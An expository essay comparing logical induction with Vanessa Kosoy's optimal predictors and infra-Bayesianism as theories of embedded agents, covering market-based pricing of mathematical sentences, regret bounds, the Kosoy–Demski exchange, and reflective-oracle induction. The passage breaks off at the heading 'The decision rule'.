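# Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and logical induction as theories of embedded agents

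## Two ways to assign probabilities to unfinished computations

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign good probabilities to mathematical statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, objects that it describes a reasoner's beliefs but gives no guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. She has developed other theories, including infra-Bayesianism, to provide such guarantees.

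Garrabrant and his co-authors developed logical induction at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which also supported Kosoy's work. In 2016 both were studying what probability a reasoner should give to the result of a computation it has not finished. Kosoy's answer, the optimal predictor, differs from logical induction in nearly every technical choice.

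### Agents smaller than their world

The question is pressing for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he watches on a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. A complete model would also have to include Emmy and the model itself.

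This upsets the usual theory of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a full description of some possible environment, and discards those that its observations contradict. Proofs that the method works well often assume realizability: the true environment is one of the hypotheses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, gets realizability by considering every computable environment at once. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it. In Emmy's case the true universe is not among the hypotheses, and the proofs lapse. (Kosoy's later remedy was the incomplete model, a hypothesis that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open.)

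An embedded agent also has limited time to think. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer running a program that you know exactly. You may still be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and you have not done the calculation. You can resolve your uncertainty about the digit by thinking alone, but you need an observation to learn how the coin landed. Uncertainty of the kind you have about the digit is called logical uncertainty, which means that you know the computation or the axioms but have not worked out what follows from them.

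Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so anyone who obeys the rules must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, its probability must be zero. Several philosophers and computer scientists have suggested applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but this does not help in choosing probabilities before then.

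### Beliefs as prices

The classical defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument: if your probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that is certain to lose you money. This standard is too harsh for limited reasoners, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can make you lose money in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but restrict the bookmaker, who must use an efficient algorithm and be able to win without limit.

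Logical induction is modeled as a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share, worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price, which is its probability for the sentence. A slow theorem prover, the "deductive process", adds theorems to a list and never removes any. On day n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

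A trader is a program that issues an order on each day n to buy or sell shares in sentences. It must write the order in time at most polynomial in n. The order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a small change in the order.

Many shares will never pay out, so the definition of exploiting the market values a trader's cash and shares in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems emitted so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has at most 50t cents at risk before then and gains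 50 cents every day afterwards, so it exploits the market. The lower bound excludes strategies that win only by running up unlimited possible debts.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

*Logical Induction* proves that some computable prices meet this standard. The construction begins with a single trader and a rule that raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, the rule is a continuous map from the set of possible prices to itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs a dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit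 in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below a dollar.

To defeat all traders at once, the algorithm merges them into one weighted mixture. It lists every polynomial-time trader and lets the first n take part on day n. It runs each trader under every whole-dollar budget, scaling orders down so that a trader with budget b can never lose more than b dollars. Trader number k with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any trader could exploit the market, the mixture could too, because it would collect a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and lose at most 2 dollars on all the others together. But the prices keep the mixture's total gain below 1 dollar, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

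Requiring trades to vary continuously with prices also resolves a paradox about a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought the sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, the market would have no stable price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, so a stable price exists. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents.

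### The digits of pi

Suppose the sentence for day n is "the nth digit of pi is a 7", and the market prices it at 5 cents that day. About one digit in ten is a 7. A trader buys the day's share, waits for the theorem prover to settle it, and then buys again. After a thousand shares, the trader has spent 50 dollars and received about 100. The profit averages 5 cents a share and grows without limit.

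Two refinements make this strategy legal. First, the trader must never hold more than one unsettled share. If it bought every day while the proofs fell further behind, all its unsettled shares would always be worthless in some plausible world, and its possible losses would be unbounded. Second, it must reduce its orders gradually as the price rises, for instance by buying a full share below 6 cents, fractions between 6 and 8 cents, and nothing above 8 cents. If the price were stuck at 15 cents instead, a trader could sell shares, receiving 15 cents for each and paying out 10 on average. Traders could exploit any lasting gap in the same way, however small, so the price must tend to 10 cents.

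The general theorem covers any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient program can generate and that is pseudorandom with frequency p. This means that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the frequency of truth differs from p. The digits in the example are strictly too easy, because a program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, and a logical inductor would learn to get it right. For their formal example, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody expects an efficient way to compute the digit. The price of each such sentence stays near 10 cents until the theorem prover proves or disproves it, and then goes to $0 or $1.

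### What follows from the criterion

The paper derives dozens of properties from this one criterion, nearly all by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. Four of these properties matter most.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the consistent ways of completing the axioms, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.

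**Learning ahead of deduction.** If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Each single case "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. A logical inductor comes to assign the nth case a probability near 1 by day n, even if the run would finish long after that. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy, who had reason to believe the next of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

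The prices are calibrated in the sense that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, one unpredictable digit decides the next thousand sentences together, another decides the next ten thousand, and so on. The right price for each of these sentences is 50 cents, but the proportion that have turned out true will be far from 50% most of the time.

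**Self-trust.** The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence today tends to equal its current expectation of the probability it will assign on any later day whose date is easy to compute. Conditional on that later probability exceeding p, today's probability for the sentence is also roughly at least p. A logical inductor therefore never settles into thinking a sentence unlikely while fully expecting to find it likely the next day.

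These are statements about what happens eventually, and no computable function bounds how long that takes. "Logical Induction" lists this among the drawbacks of its approach.

### Optimal predictors

Kosoy (2016) opens *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (the paper's name for optimal predictors) with a bet. You are out walking with a friend when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. Your friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you can estimate the probability that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln 7614829 numbers around that size is prime, or about 6%. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. Kosoy gives the result as about 22%, though without rounding along the way it is nearer 24%. At 10 to 1 you need only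 a 9% chance to break even, so you accept the bet. You lose, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

The bet was still a good one. If you had continued by trial division, each failed division would have raised your estimate, to a little over 60% just before you reached 271. The estimate measures what you can learn about the number with a given amount of work, and Kosoy's definition makes that amount explicit.

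Fix a set L of strings, the questions whose answer is yes, and let χ(x) be 1 if x is in L and 0 if it isn't. For each size k, fix a probability distribution from which the question x comes. A predictor P takes k and x, runs for a time polynomial in k and outputs a number. It is optimal if for every other polynomial-time predictor Q there is a negligible function ε, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, such that for every k

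E[(P(k, x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k. No efficient rival does noticeably better on average.

The output can be called a probability because it is scored by squared error. If the chance of a yes is q and you answer r, your expected squared error is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is smallest at r = q. Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal predictors are calibrated, their values add for mutually exclusive events, and conditional probabilities are the same whether one divides two predictors or builds one for the restricted set of questions. Any two optimal predictors for the same problem differ, on average, by a vanishing amount.

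Primality was only an illustration, since a polynomial-time test has been known since 2002 and the optimal polynomial-time predictor is simply that test. In cryptography the uncertainty would remain, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given such a function f, one can arrange that some bit of the secret input y cannot be guessed efficiently from f(y). The best efficient predictor of that bit is then the constant ½, even though f(y) may determine the bit completely.

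Kosoy has two broad theorems on when optimal predictors exist. Both use a particular notion of "vanishing", chosen so that polynomially more computing power yields at most a vanishing improvement. If predictors may use short advice strings, every problem has an optimal predictor. Advice is extra information that depends on the size of the question and the time allowed, but not on the question itself, and its length need only be logarithmic in those two quantities. The proof uses the best short program for the problem as the advice. It doesn't show how to find that program, and for some problems no algorithm can.

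The other theorem is more useful. It applies to samplable problems, those for which an efficient program can generate questions together with answers that are right on average. The unguessable bit is samplable because a program can pick y first and then compute f(y) and the bit. Every samplable problem has an optimal predictor that needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses, so it needs none if the sampler uses none. The predictor generates a batch of solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and applies that program to the question at hand.

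### Sentences against questions

A logical inductor gets its statistics from a history of similar sentences, while an optimal predictor gets them from a population of similar questions. The digits of pi illustrate the difference. If a logical inductor is given one hard sentence a day, each saying that a particular digit is a 7, it assigns each sentence 10%. For an optimal predictor given the same sequence, with a single question for each k, the answer 10% fails. The constant predictor 0 has no error whenever the digit is not a 7, and the constant predictor 1 has none whenever it is. An optimal predictor must nearly match both, so it would have to be nearly perfect, and if no efficient program is, then no optimal predictor exists without advice. Kosoy uses an argument of this kind to show that some problems have no optimal predictor without advice. If the position of the digit is instead drawn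 at random from the first 2ᵏ places, 10% is the optimal answer, provided that the digits look random to efficient programs.

A logical inductor needs a formal theory and a theorem prover, and it assigns probabilities to every sentence in the theory's language, including sentences about those probabilities. An optimal predictor needs a distribution over questions and covers only the questions in that distribution. It must answer in polynomial time, whereas the logical induction algorithm does not.

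Kosoy doubts that the wider coverage is worth having. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled with a known amount of computation, but a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might never be settled. If an odd perfect number exists, finding it may take any length of time, and if none exists, no direct check will confirm it. The bettors could agree to accept a proof instead, but they would have to be certain that the axioms are consistent, and they could not know in advance whether a proof exists. The hardest case is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and there is nothing to inspect, so it is unclear what assigning it a probability of 30% would mean.

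Logical induction does assign prices to undecidable sentences, using plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, every plausible world values the holding at 10 dollars or more, although neither share will ever pay out. To prevent trades like this, the prices of undecidable sentences must be consistent with one another. They must also stay away from 0 and 1. If the price of an undecidable sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, never spending more than a dollar, while the value of the shares grew without limit in some plausible world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reasoner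 who has avoided 0 and 1 can later take an undecided sentence as a new axiom and still have coherent beliefs. Between those limits, the criterion does not single out one value for the continuum hypothesis. This seems to me to leave Kosoy's question unanswered, since the price reflects consistency with other prices, not a fact that would settle a bet.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) make a related complaint in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, that logical induction makes no use of the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". This slightly overstates the problem, because coherence in the limit already makes "some number has property F" at least as probable as "7 has property F". But logical induction lacks the step from all the instances to the general claim. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to believe, for any computable length, that no proof of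 that length derives a contradiction from the axioms, yet its probability that the axioms are consistent stays below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that no computable method can both close it and be coherent in the limit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different bet, in which two players argue over a sentence. For "there exists", the player defending the sentence names a finite set of candidates; for "for all", the attacker names a finite set of cases. They continue until only a finite calculation remains, and the winner gets a dollar. The price of the sentence is what traders would pay to play as the defender. Every finished game ends in a check that someone can carry out, which Kosoy found lacking in a bet on odd perfect numbers. The drawback is that the price no longer has to match a trader's probability that the sentence is true, because a sentence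 can be true while nobody knows the winning moves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that some such drawback is unavoidable, because once sentences may alternate "there exists" and "for all" four times, no computable scheme of payouts converges to 1 dollar for every true sentence and to nothing for every false one.

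## The objection that logical induction describes beliefs and not agents

An agent could consult a logical inductor, get excellent probabilities and still act badly. Kosoy's main complaint is that logical induction doesn't rule this out. She wants a theory of agents to include a different kind of theorem, called a regret bound.

### Regret

Suppose you can play one of two slot machines each day. One pays a dollar every time and the other never pays, but you don't know which is which. Someone who knew would earn a dollar a day, and your regret is the difference between their earnings and yours. If you choose by coin toss every day, your regret grows by 50 cents a day on average, to about 500 dollars after 1,000 days. If you try one machine and then stay with whichever one pays, your regret never exceeds a dollar. A regret bound is a proved limit on regret, like the one-dollar limit here, and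 it has to hold whichever machine pays.

When payouts vary from day to day, regret usually keeps growing, but it can grow slowly. If regret is provably at most √n dollars after n days, the agent may fall 10 dollars short in the first 100 days and 100 dollars short in the first 10,000. Its average regret drops from 10 cents a day to 1 cent, so in the long run the agent does nearly as well as if it had known the facts from the start.

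In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that an agent has learned a fact when it acts as well as anyone could who knew it. A bound on how far the agent falls short of that standard also shows how long the learning takes, which matters if an AI has to learn what people value within a practical time. An ideal Bayesian agent does well on average across the universes it considers possible, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in the one we live in. Kosoy also notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet we can write code and design rockets, which suggests to her that some general guarantee underlies intelligence.

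The standard is hard to meet. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a dollar a day forever and the other to nothing. No agent can have a useful regret bound here, because it can't recover from a wrong choice. Kosoy calls irreversible situations like this traps. Passwords cause a milder difficulty. An agent that knows a 20-bit password can type it in 20 keystrokes, but one that has to guess needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million keystrokes, so a simple environment can take very long to learn. Kosoy attributes both difficulties to the usual way of defining guarantees, which she thinks needs repair.

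### The complaints against the 2016 theory

The most basic of the four complaints in Kosoy's agenda is that logical induction is only about knowledge, because its definition includes no actions or rewards.

Garrabrant himself has described how an agent that relies on a logical inductor can choose badly. The agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It uses the inductor to predict the result of each choice and takes whichever looks better. Suppose an influential trader bets that taking the ten would yield nothing. The agent then takes the five, so the bet is never tested and the trader never loses its money. Whether this happens can depend on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. The agent's regret grows by 5 dollars each time it takes the five, although no trader can exploit the prices.

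To compare actions, an agent has to ask what would happen if it did something it will not do. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove anything satisfactory about a logical inductor's answers to such questions. They also write that their algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm", by which they mean that it doesn't choose what to think about. This is a narrower point than Kosoy's complaint.

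Kosoy also objects that the guarantees describe only the long run. Every logical inductor has this fault, as a short proof in the 2016 paper shows. Suppose you could compute, for any sentence, a deadline by which its price must come within a given distance of a dollar if it is a theorem. You could then search for a proof of the sentence while watching for a missed deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, you would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price would settle below a dollar and eventually miss some deadline. Either way, you would learn whether the sentence is provable, which no algorithm can decide for every sentence. The proof rules out computing such deadlines for all sentences, but useful ones might still exist for narrower classes of sentence, a question Garrabrant and colleagues leave open.

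A logical inductor also cannot choose which theorems it sees. If the theorem prover works through proofs in order of length, a reasoner interested in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) must first process every irrelevant theorem with a shorter proof. Kosoy calls this way of learning "astronomically inefficient". Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example and say they know of no obvious way to direct a logical inductor towards the conjecture. They suggest that a separate algorithm might allocate the computing time and consult a partly trained logical inductor, but they call the idea speculative.

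Logical induction puts a time limit on the traders, so Kosoy's complaint that it ignores how much computation reasoning takes is not entirely right. It puts no limit on the reasoner, though, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner's running time as "abysmal". They propose trying a small set of very fast traders in a limited domain, using standard approximation methods to find the prices, and leave the question of whether this would work to experiment.

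The remaining complaint is that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to learn better. Traders can see past prices, and those that profit can place larger bets, so in one sense the market learns which traders should have more influence. But nothing it learns changes the list of traders, the search for prices or the order of the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor finds new theories by "sheer brute force".

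Both sides therefore agreed on most of Kosoy's list from the beginning. Garrabrant and colleagues never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal. Its central idea, now common in machine learning, is to combine the advice of many experts and give more weight to the accurate ones. Kosoy allows that logical induction may yet be useful in her own framework. She disagrees with defenders of logical induction about how valuable a theory of good belief is before anyone has connected it to good action.

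### Whether logic helps an agent act

Demski defended the connection in an online exchange with Kosoy in 2019. Kosoy had maintained that an agent should judge its hypotheses by how well they predict what it perceives, and that it needs no logic to do this. Demski asked why prediction should matter to an agent whose goal is reward, since it could simply keep the strategies that earn the most. Yet prediction seems to help, because an agent can learn a great deal by watching before it acts. Demski's explanation is that prediction works as a proxy for earning reward because the agent gets plenty of feedback on its predictions and skill at predicting carries over.

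He then argued that logic is another such proxy. An agent can learn about a situation by working through computations before it has observed any similar situation. For example, an agent that has just understood the rules of chess should be able to improve by exploring possible games in its head, so that thinking time limits its play rather than the number of games it has played. Demski would let such an agent think about any computation, including those that may never finish, because any rule for excluding some of them might exclude something useful.

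Kosoy replied that prediction, unlike logic, has proved useful in the theory of agents. A regret bound is stated only in terms of reward, but the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds make predictions. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then update. She knew of no natural model in which logic plays a comparable part, but said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. An agent will run any program for only a limited time, and she expected that proving theorems about programs that don't finish in that time would be either intractable or redundant.

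Demski instead had in mind an agent that would test ways of reasoning on programs it could run, then use the successful ones on programs that would take too long to run. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit but saw no need for formal logic in it.

Her comparison with prediction is strong because she can cite theorems, but it isn't conclusive. The fact that a predicting algorithm meets a regret bound does not show that an agent must predict to meet it. Demski had already raised the possibility that a strategy selected for reward alone could do its predicting internally, in which case the standard theory might give no reason to favour prediction either. If so, the lack of a theorem about logic could be a weakness in the theory rather than in logic.

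Demski also denied that a theory must improve a regret bound to be worth having. He had learned from logical induction how a reasoner can rationally come to believe a mathematical conjecture without a proof, and he counted this as progress in understanding intelligence. He suspected that Kosoy had a fixed notion of regret and judged ideas by whether they reduced regret in that sense, whereas he was still looking for the right notion. Kosoy rejected this description. She said that she refines her notions of regret too, but that before people use an idea about intelligence to justify an algorithm, she wants them to state it as a property they could prove of an agent.

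### Who supplies the practice problems

Kosoy and Demski agree that one should judge a learning agent on a sequence of similar problems, because any learner can get a single case wrong. They disagree about where the agent's practice problems come from.

Demski's example is counterlogical mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, computes the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once you have worked out that the digit is odd, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing.

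Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying, because it chooses the policy that looks best in advance, before updating on observations. Logical induction doesn't specify which day's probabilities count as "in advance", and the probability it assigns to an odd digit being even eventually goes to zero. An early defence of infra-Bayesianism included the complaint that logical induction doesn't reproduce UDT in any non-trivial way and offers no interesting guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. By contrast, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Vanessa and Diffractor), presents infra-Bayesianism as leading naturally to an implementation of UDT.

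Demski had tried to solve the problem by having the agent compare each policy's average result over a training sequence. If half the digits in the sequence are even, paying earns 4,950 dollars on average and the agent learns to pay. If only one digit in 200 is even, paying loses 49.50 dollars on average and the agent learns to refuse. Because the agent's decision depended on who chose the sequence and how, Demski adopted a condition that he credits to Jack Gallagher, under which we may judge the agent on a sequence of problems, but the agent must decide each one without being told the sequence. It has to find comparable cases itself among the computations it can think about.

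Kosoy answered that an agent needs a training sequence, since otherwise it would never learn even the rules of chess. Demski accepted this for the rules, but said his point was about learning to play well. Kosoy raised the same question about Omega in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). In counterfactual mugging, the original version of the problem, Omega tosses a coin. She asked how an agent could learn from experience that Omega's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. If the agent could commit itself in advance, it could observe how Omega responded to the commitment, and ordinary learning would be enough. She was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should have to solve the problem without being able to commit. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she listed counterfactual mugging among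 the paradoxes that infra-Bayesianism basically solves.

She also showed how to get some of what Demski wanted without logic. Her example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program as input and must have an answer ready at every step. After each step, the run has a small chance of ending. If it ends, the programs' current answers become the players' moves.

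One possible program begins with "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and copies the opponent's answer as soon as the simulation produces one. Suppose this takes ten steps and the chance of ending is 1% per step. Against this copier, a program that always defects scores 3 about 10% of the time, when the copier is still cooperating at the end, and 1 otherwise, for an average of about 1.2. Two copiers score 2 each, so neither player gains by switching to defection.

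The programs play only once, but computing time takes the place of repeated rounds. Demski had made a similar claim about reasoning, that "in logical time, all games are iterated games". Kosoy's game supports his claim to that extent, though it uses simulation instead of theorem proving. But it doesn't show that learning agents would end up cooperating, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

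### Agents that choose what to compute

During the same exchange Kosoy proposed a model, originally called Turing reinforcement learning, that became the metacognitive agent. The agent acts on the world and observes it, but it can also run programs of its choice and observe their outputs. It learns about computations as it learns about the world, by trial and observation, and its beliefs about one can affect its beliefs about the other.

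Her example has two programs that always give the same output, one short but slow and the other long but fast. Suppose the short program predicts the world correctly. The agent can learn this from few observations, because it starts by giving simple hypotheses a high probability, but it can't make much use of predictions that arrive too late to act on. The fast program's predictions would arrive in time, but because that program is long, the agent would need very many observations to learn it directly. The agent can instead use spare computing time to learn that the two programs agree, and then use the fast one to make predictions it already has reason to trust.

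Suppose, for example, that the programs are 20 and 1,000 bits long and that each observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The agent then needs about 20 observations to find the short program and about 1,000 to find the long one. If it instead finds the long program by comparing it with the short one, it needs about 1,000 runs of the short program, which is slow. At an hour per run, that takes about six weeks of computing but no further observations of the world. Chess is similar, in that its rules are short and determine the best move through exhaustive search, but a program that finds good moves quickly is much longer.

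This restates Demski's learning by thinking as a claim one might prove. Kosoy suggested that the number of physical observations an agent needs should depend on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the number of programs it must run should depend on the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis.

She applied the model to another of Demski's problems, in which the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against a predictor with less computing power. The predictor simulates the agent and cooperates if it foresees cooperation. If the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate, the simulation fails and, in the simplest version, the predictor defects. The agent can learn from experience that the predictor cooperates if the agent avoids such programs and cooperates, which guarantees the agent 2 points a round. The agent thus learns when to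 stop computing, which a logical inductor has no means of doing.

By 2023 Kosoy also hoped that metacognitive agents would help with traps. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by experiment. It can then use those facts to plan more carefully in a world where mistakes may be irreversible. One possible starting point is existing work on automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Algorithms can identify an unknown automaton with a reasonable number of queries if they can run it on chosen inputs and get a counterexample whenever they guess wrong.

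But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents all this as a direction for research. Kosoy designed metacognitive agents to avoid each of her four complaints, but she had not yet proved that they do. In 2023, logical induction was a finished theory of belief with no regret bound, while her theory of agents under logical uncertainty was still a plan, and its regret bounds had yet to be proved.

Kosoy told Demski that logical induction had influenced her to move away from "Bayesian purism" and towards incomplete models, but that she didn't think logic was the important part. A trader is partial in the same way as an incomplete model, since it can profit from one regularity without making predictions about anything else.

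### Actions and goals as beliefs

A series of posts begun in 2026 on the forum LessWrong tries to derive a theory of agency from logical induction itself. It starts with a predictor whose beliefs control some device. An accurate predictor will learn which of its beliefs the device responds to. The proposal defines actions as events that happen because the predictor believes they will, and goals as statements that the predictor thinks likely and that depend on those beliefs. Logical induction suits this because a logical inductor can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

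The definitions show how one might recognise an agent in a system that only predicts, but they don't show that the agent will do well. Suppose a robot arm rises whenever the price of "the arm will rise" is above 50 cents. The predictor is accurate whether it sets the price near a dollar, which makes the arm rise, or near zero, which keeps it down. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't favour the higher price, even if raising the arm earns a reward.

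The series treats Garrabrant's problem of the two bills the same way. On this view, an agent that always takes the five-dollar bill strongly prefers it because of the order of the agent's traders. A utility function that ranks the ten higher does not describe this agent, and anyone who wants an agent that takes the ten can reorder the traders. This may be a reasonable way to describe agents whose goals nobody specified, but it does not answer Kosoy, because it removes the standard by which taking the five was a mistake. The agent still gets 5 dollars less than it could have every time, and the proposal does not limit the total loss.

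## Infra-Bayesianism and the guarantees it gives

Suppose you watch an endless sequence of bits in which the second bit of every pair copies the first: 00, 11, 11, 00 and so on. You don't know whether the first bits come from coin flips, an opponent who reads your forecasts, or a process too complex for any computer to reproduce. You should still be able to learn the copying rule. A Bayesian reasoner may not, because each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to every bit, and all of them may be wrong about the first bit of each pair.

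Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that leave those bits open. The incomplete model for this sequence is the set of probability distributions under which the copying rule holds with probability 1. The set is convex because a weighted average of two distributions that obey the rule also obeys it. You can't replace the set with the average of its members, because the average would again make definite predictions about the first bits. Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because every hypothesis they can work with is simple.

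An incomplete model can also put limits on probabilities. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it reports one of the three at random. Each value then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete model of the sensor.

### A market that learns partial rules

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved that for any countable list of incomplete models meeting some technical conditions, a single forecaster can learn every true model on the list. A model is true if it contains the true distribution. With probability 1, the distance between the forecast and each true model (updated on the observations so far) tends to zero. The part of the world that the models leave unspecified can even respond to the forecasts. In the copying example, the forecaster's probability that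 the rule will hold k pairs from now tends to 1 for every fixed k.

The proof generalises the betting market of logical induction. Kosoy calls the market a forecaster and its traders gamblers, and the gamblers bet on observations instead of sentences. As before, the prices prevent any gambler with a finite budget from winning without limit. For each incomplete model, Kosoy includes gamblers who would profit if the model were true. Suppose the copying rule is true but the forecaster keeps giving it a probability of 90%. A gambler can pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next pair matches, and gain 10 cents every time. Since these winnings can't grow without limit, the price must tend to a dollar.

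This works in general because the set of distributions is convex. A flat boundary can separate a convex set from any forecast outside it, just as a line can separate a disc from a point outside it. The boundary defines a bet that is fair at the forecaster's prices but favourable under every distribution in the set.

Three of Kosoy's criticisms of logical induction also apply to this theorem. It describes only long-run behavior, it doesn't account for how much computation the forecast takes, and it doesn't include actions or rewards.

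### A Bayesian mixture that contains itself

Kusum (2026) has since proved, in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, that a Bayesian with a rich enough collection of hypotheses can get a similar guarantee. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail on the copying sequence. Kusum cites a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that chooses the free bits using the predictor's own forecasts. The predictor then gives the correct copy a probability well below 1 infinitely often, although a normalised version of the predictor learns the rule.

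Kusum's predictor uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. Kusum mixes all the hypotheses that such programs can express, giving simpler ones more weight. The predictor is also one of those hypotheses.

This helps because the hypotheses include the mixture itself, and therefore also a rival that predicts the copied bits with certainty and repeats the mixture's forecasts for the free bits. If the rival takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture must give every sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the rival gives it. The two can differ only on the copied bits. Each time the mixture gives a correct copy a probability of ½, its probability for the whole sequence falls by half relative to the rival's, so this can happen at most 20 times.

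The theorem covers any computable upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit. If the corresponding rival takes 20 bits to describe, then on average the forecast will fall outside the limits by more than 0.1 no more than about 700 times. Kosoy's theorem gives no such numerical bound, but it covers many more kinds of observation and model. Kusum's predictor also needs the oracle, and the known oracles are computable only in the limit. A program can approach their answers, but there is no general way to compute how close it is.

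In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called reflective oracles fragile because agents that use them to model one another must agree beforehand on which oracle to use. This objection doesn't apply to Kusum's result, in which the free bits can come from anywhere. So sets of distributions are not the only remedy for prediction alone. But the mixture still assigns probabilities to the free bits, and an agent that maximised expected utility would act on those probabilities even if they were worthless.

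### The decision rule

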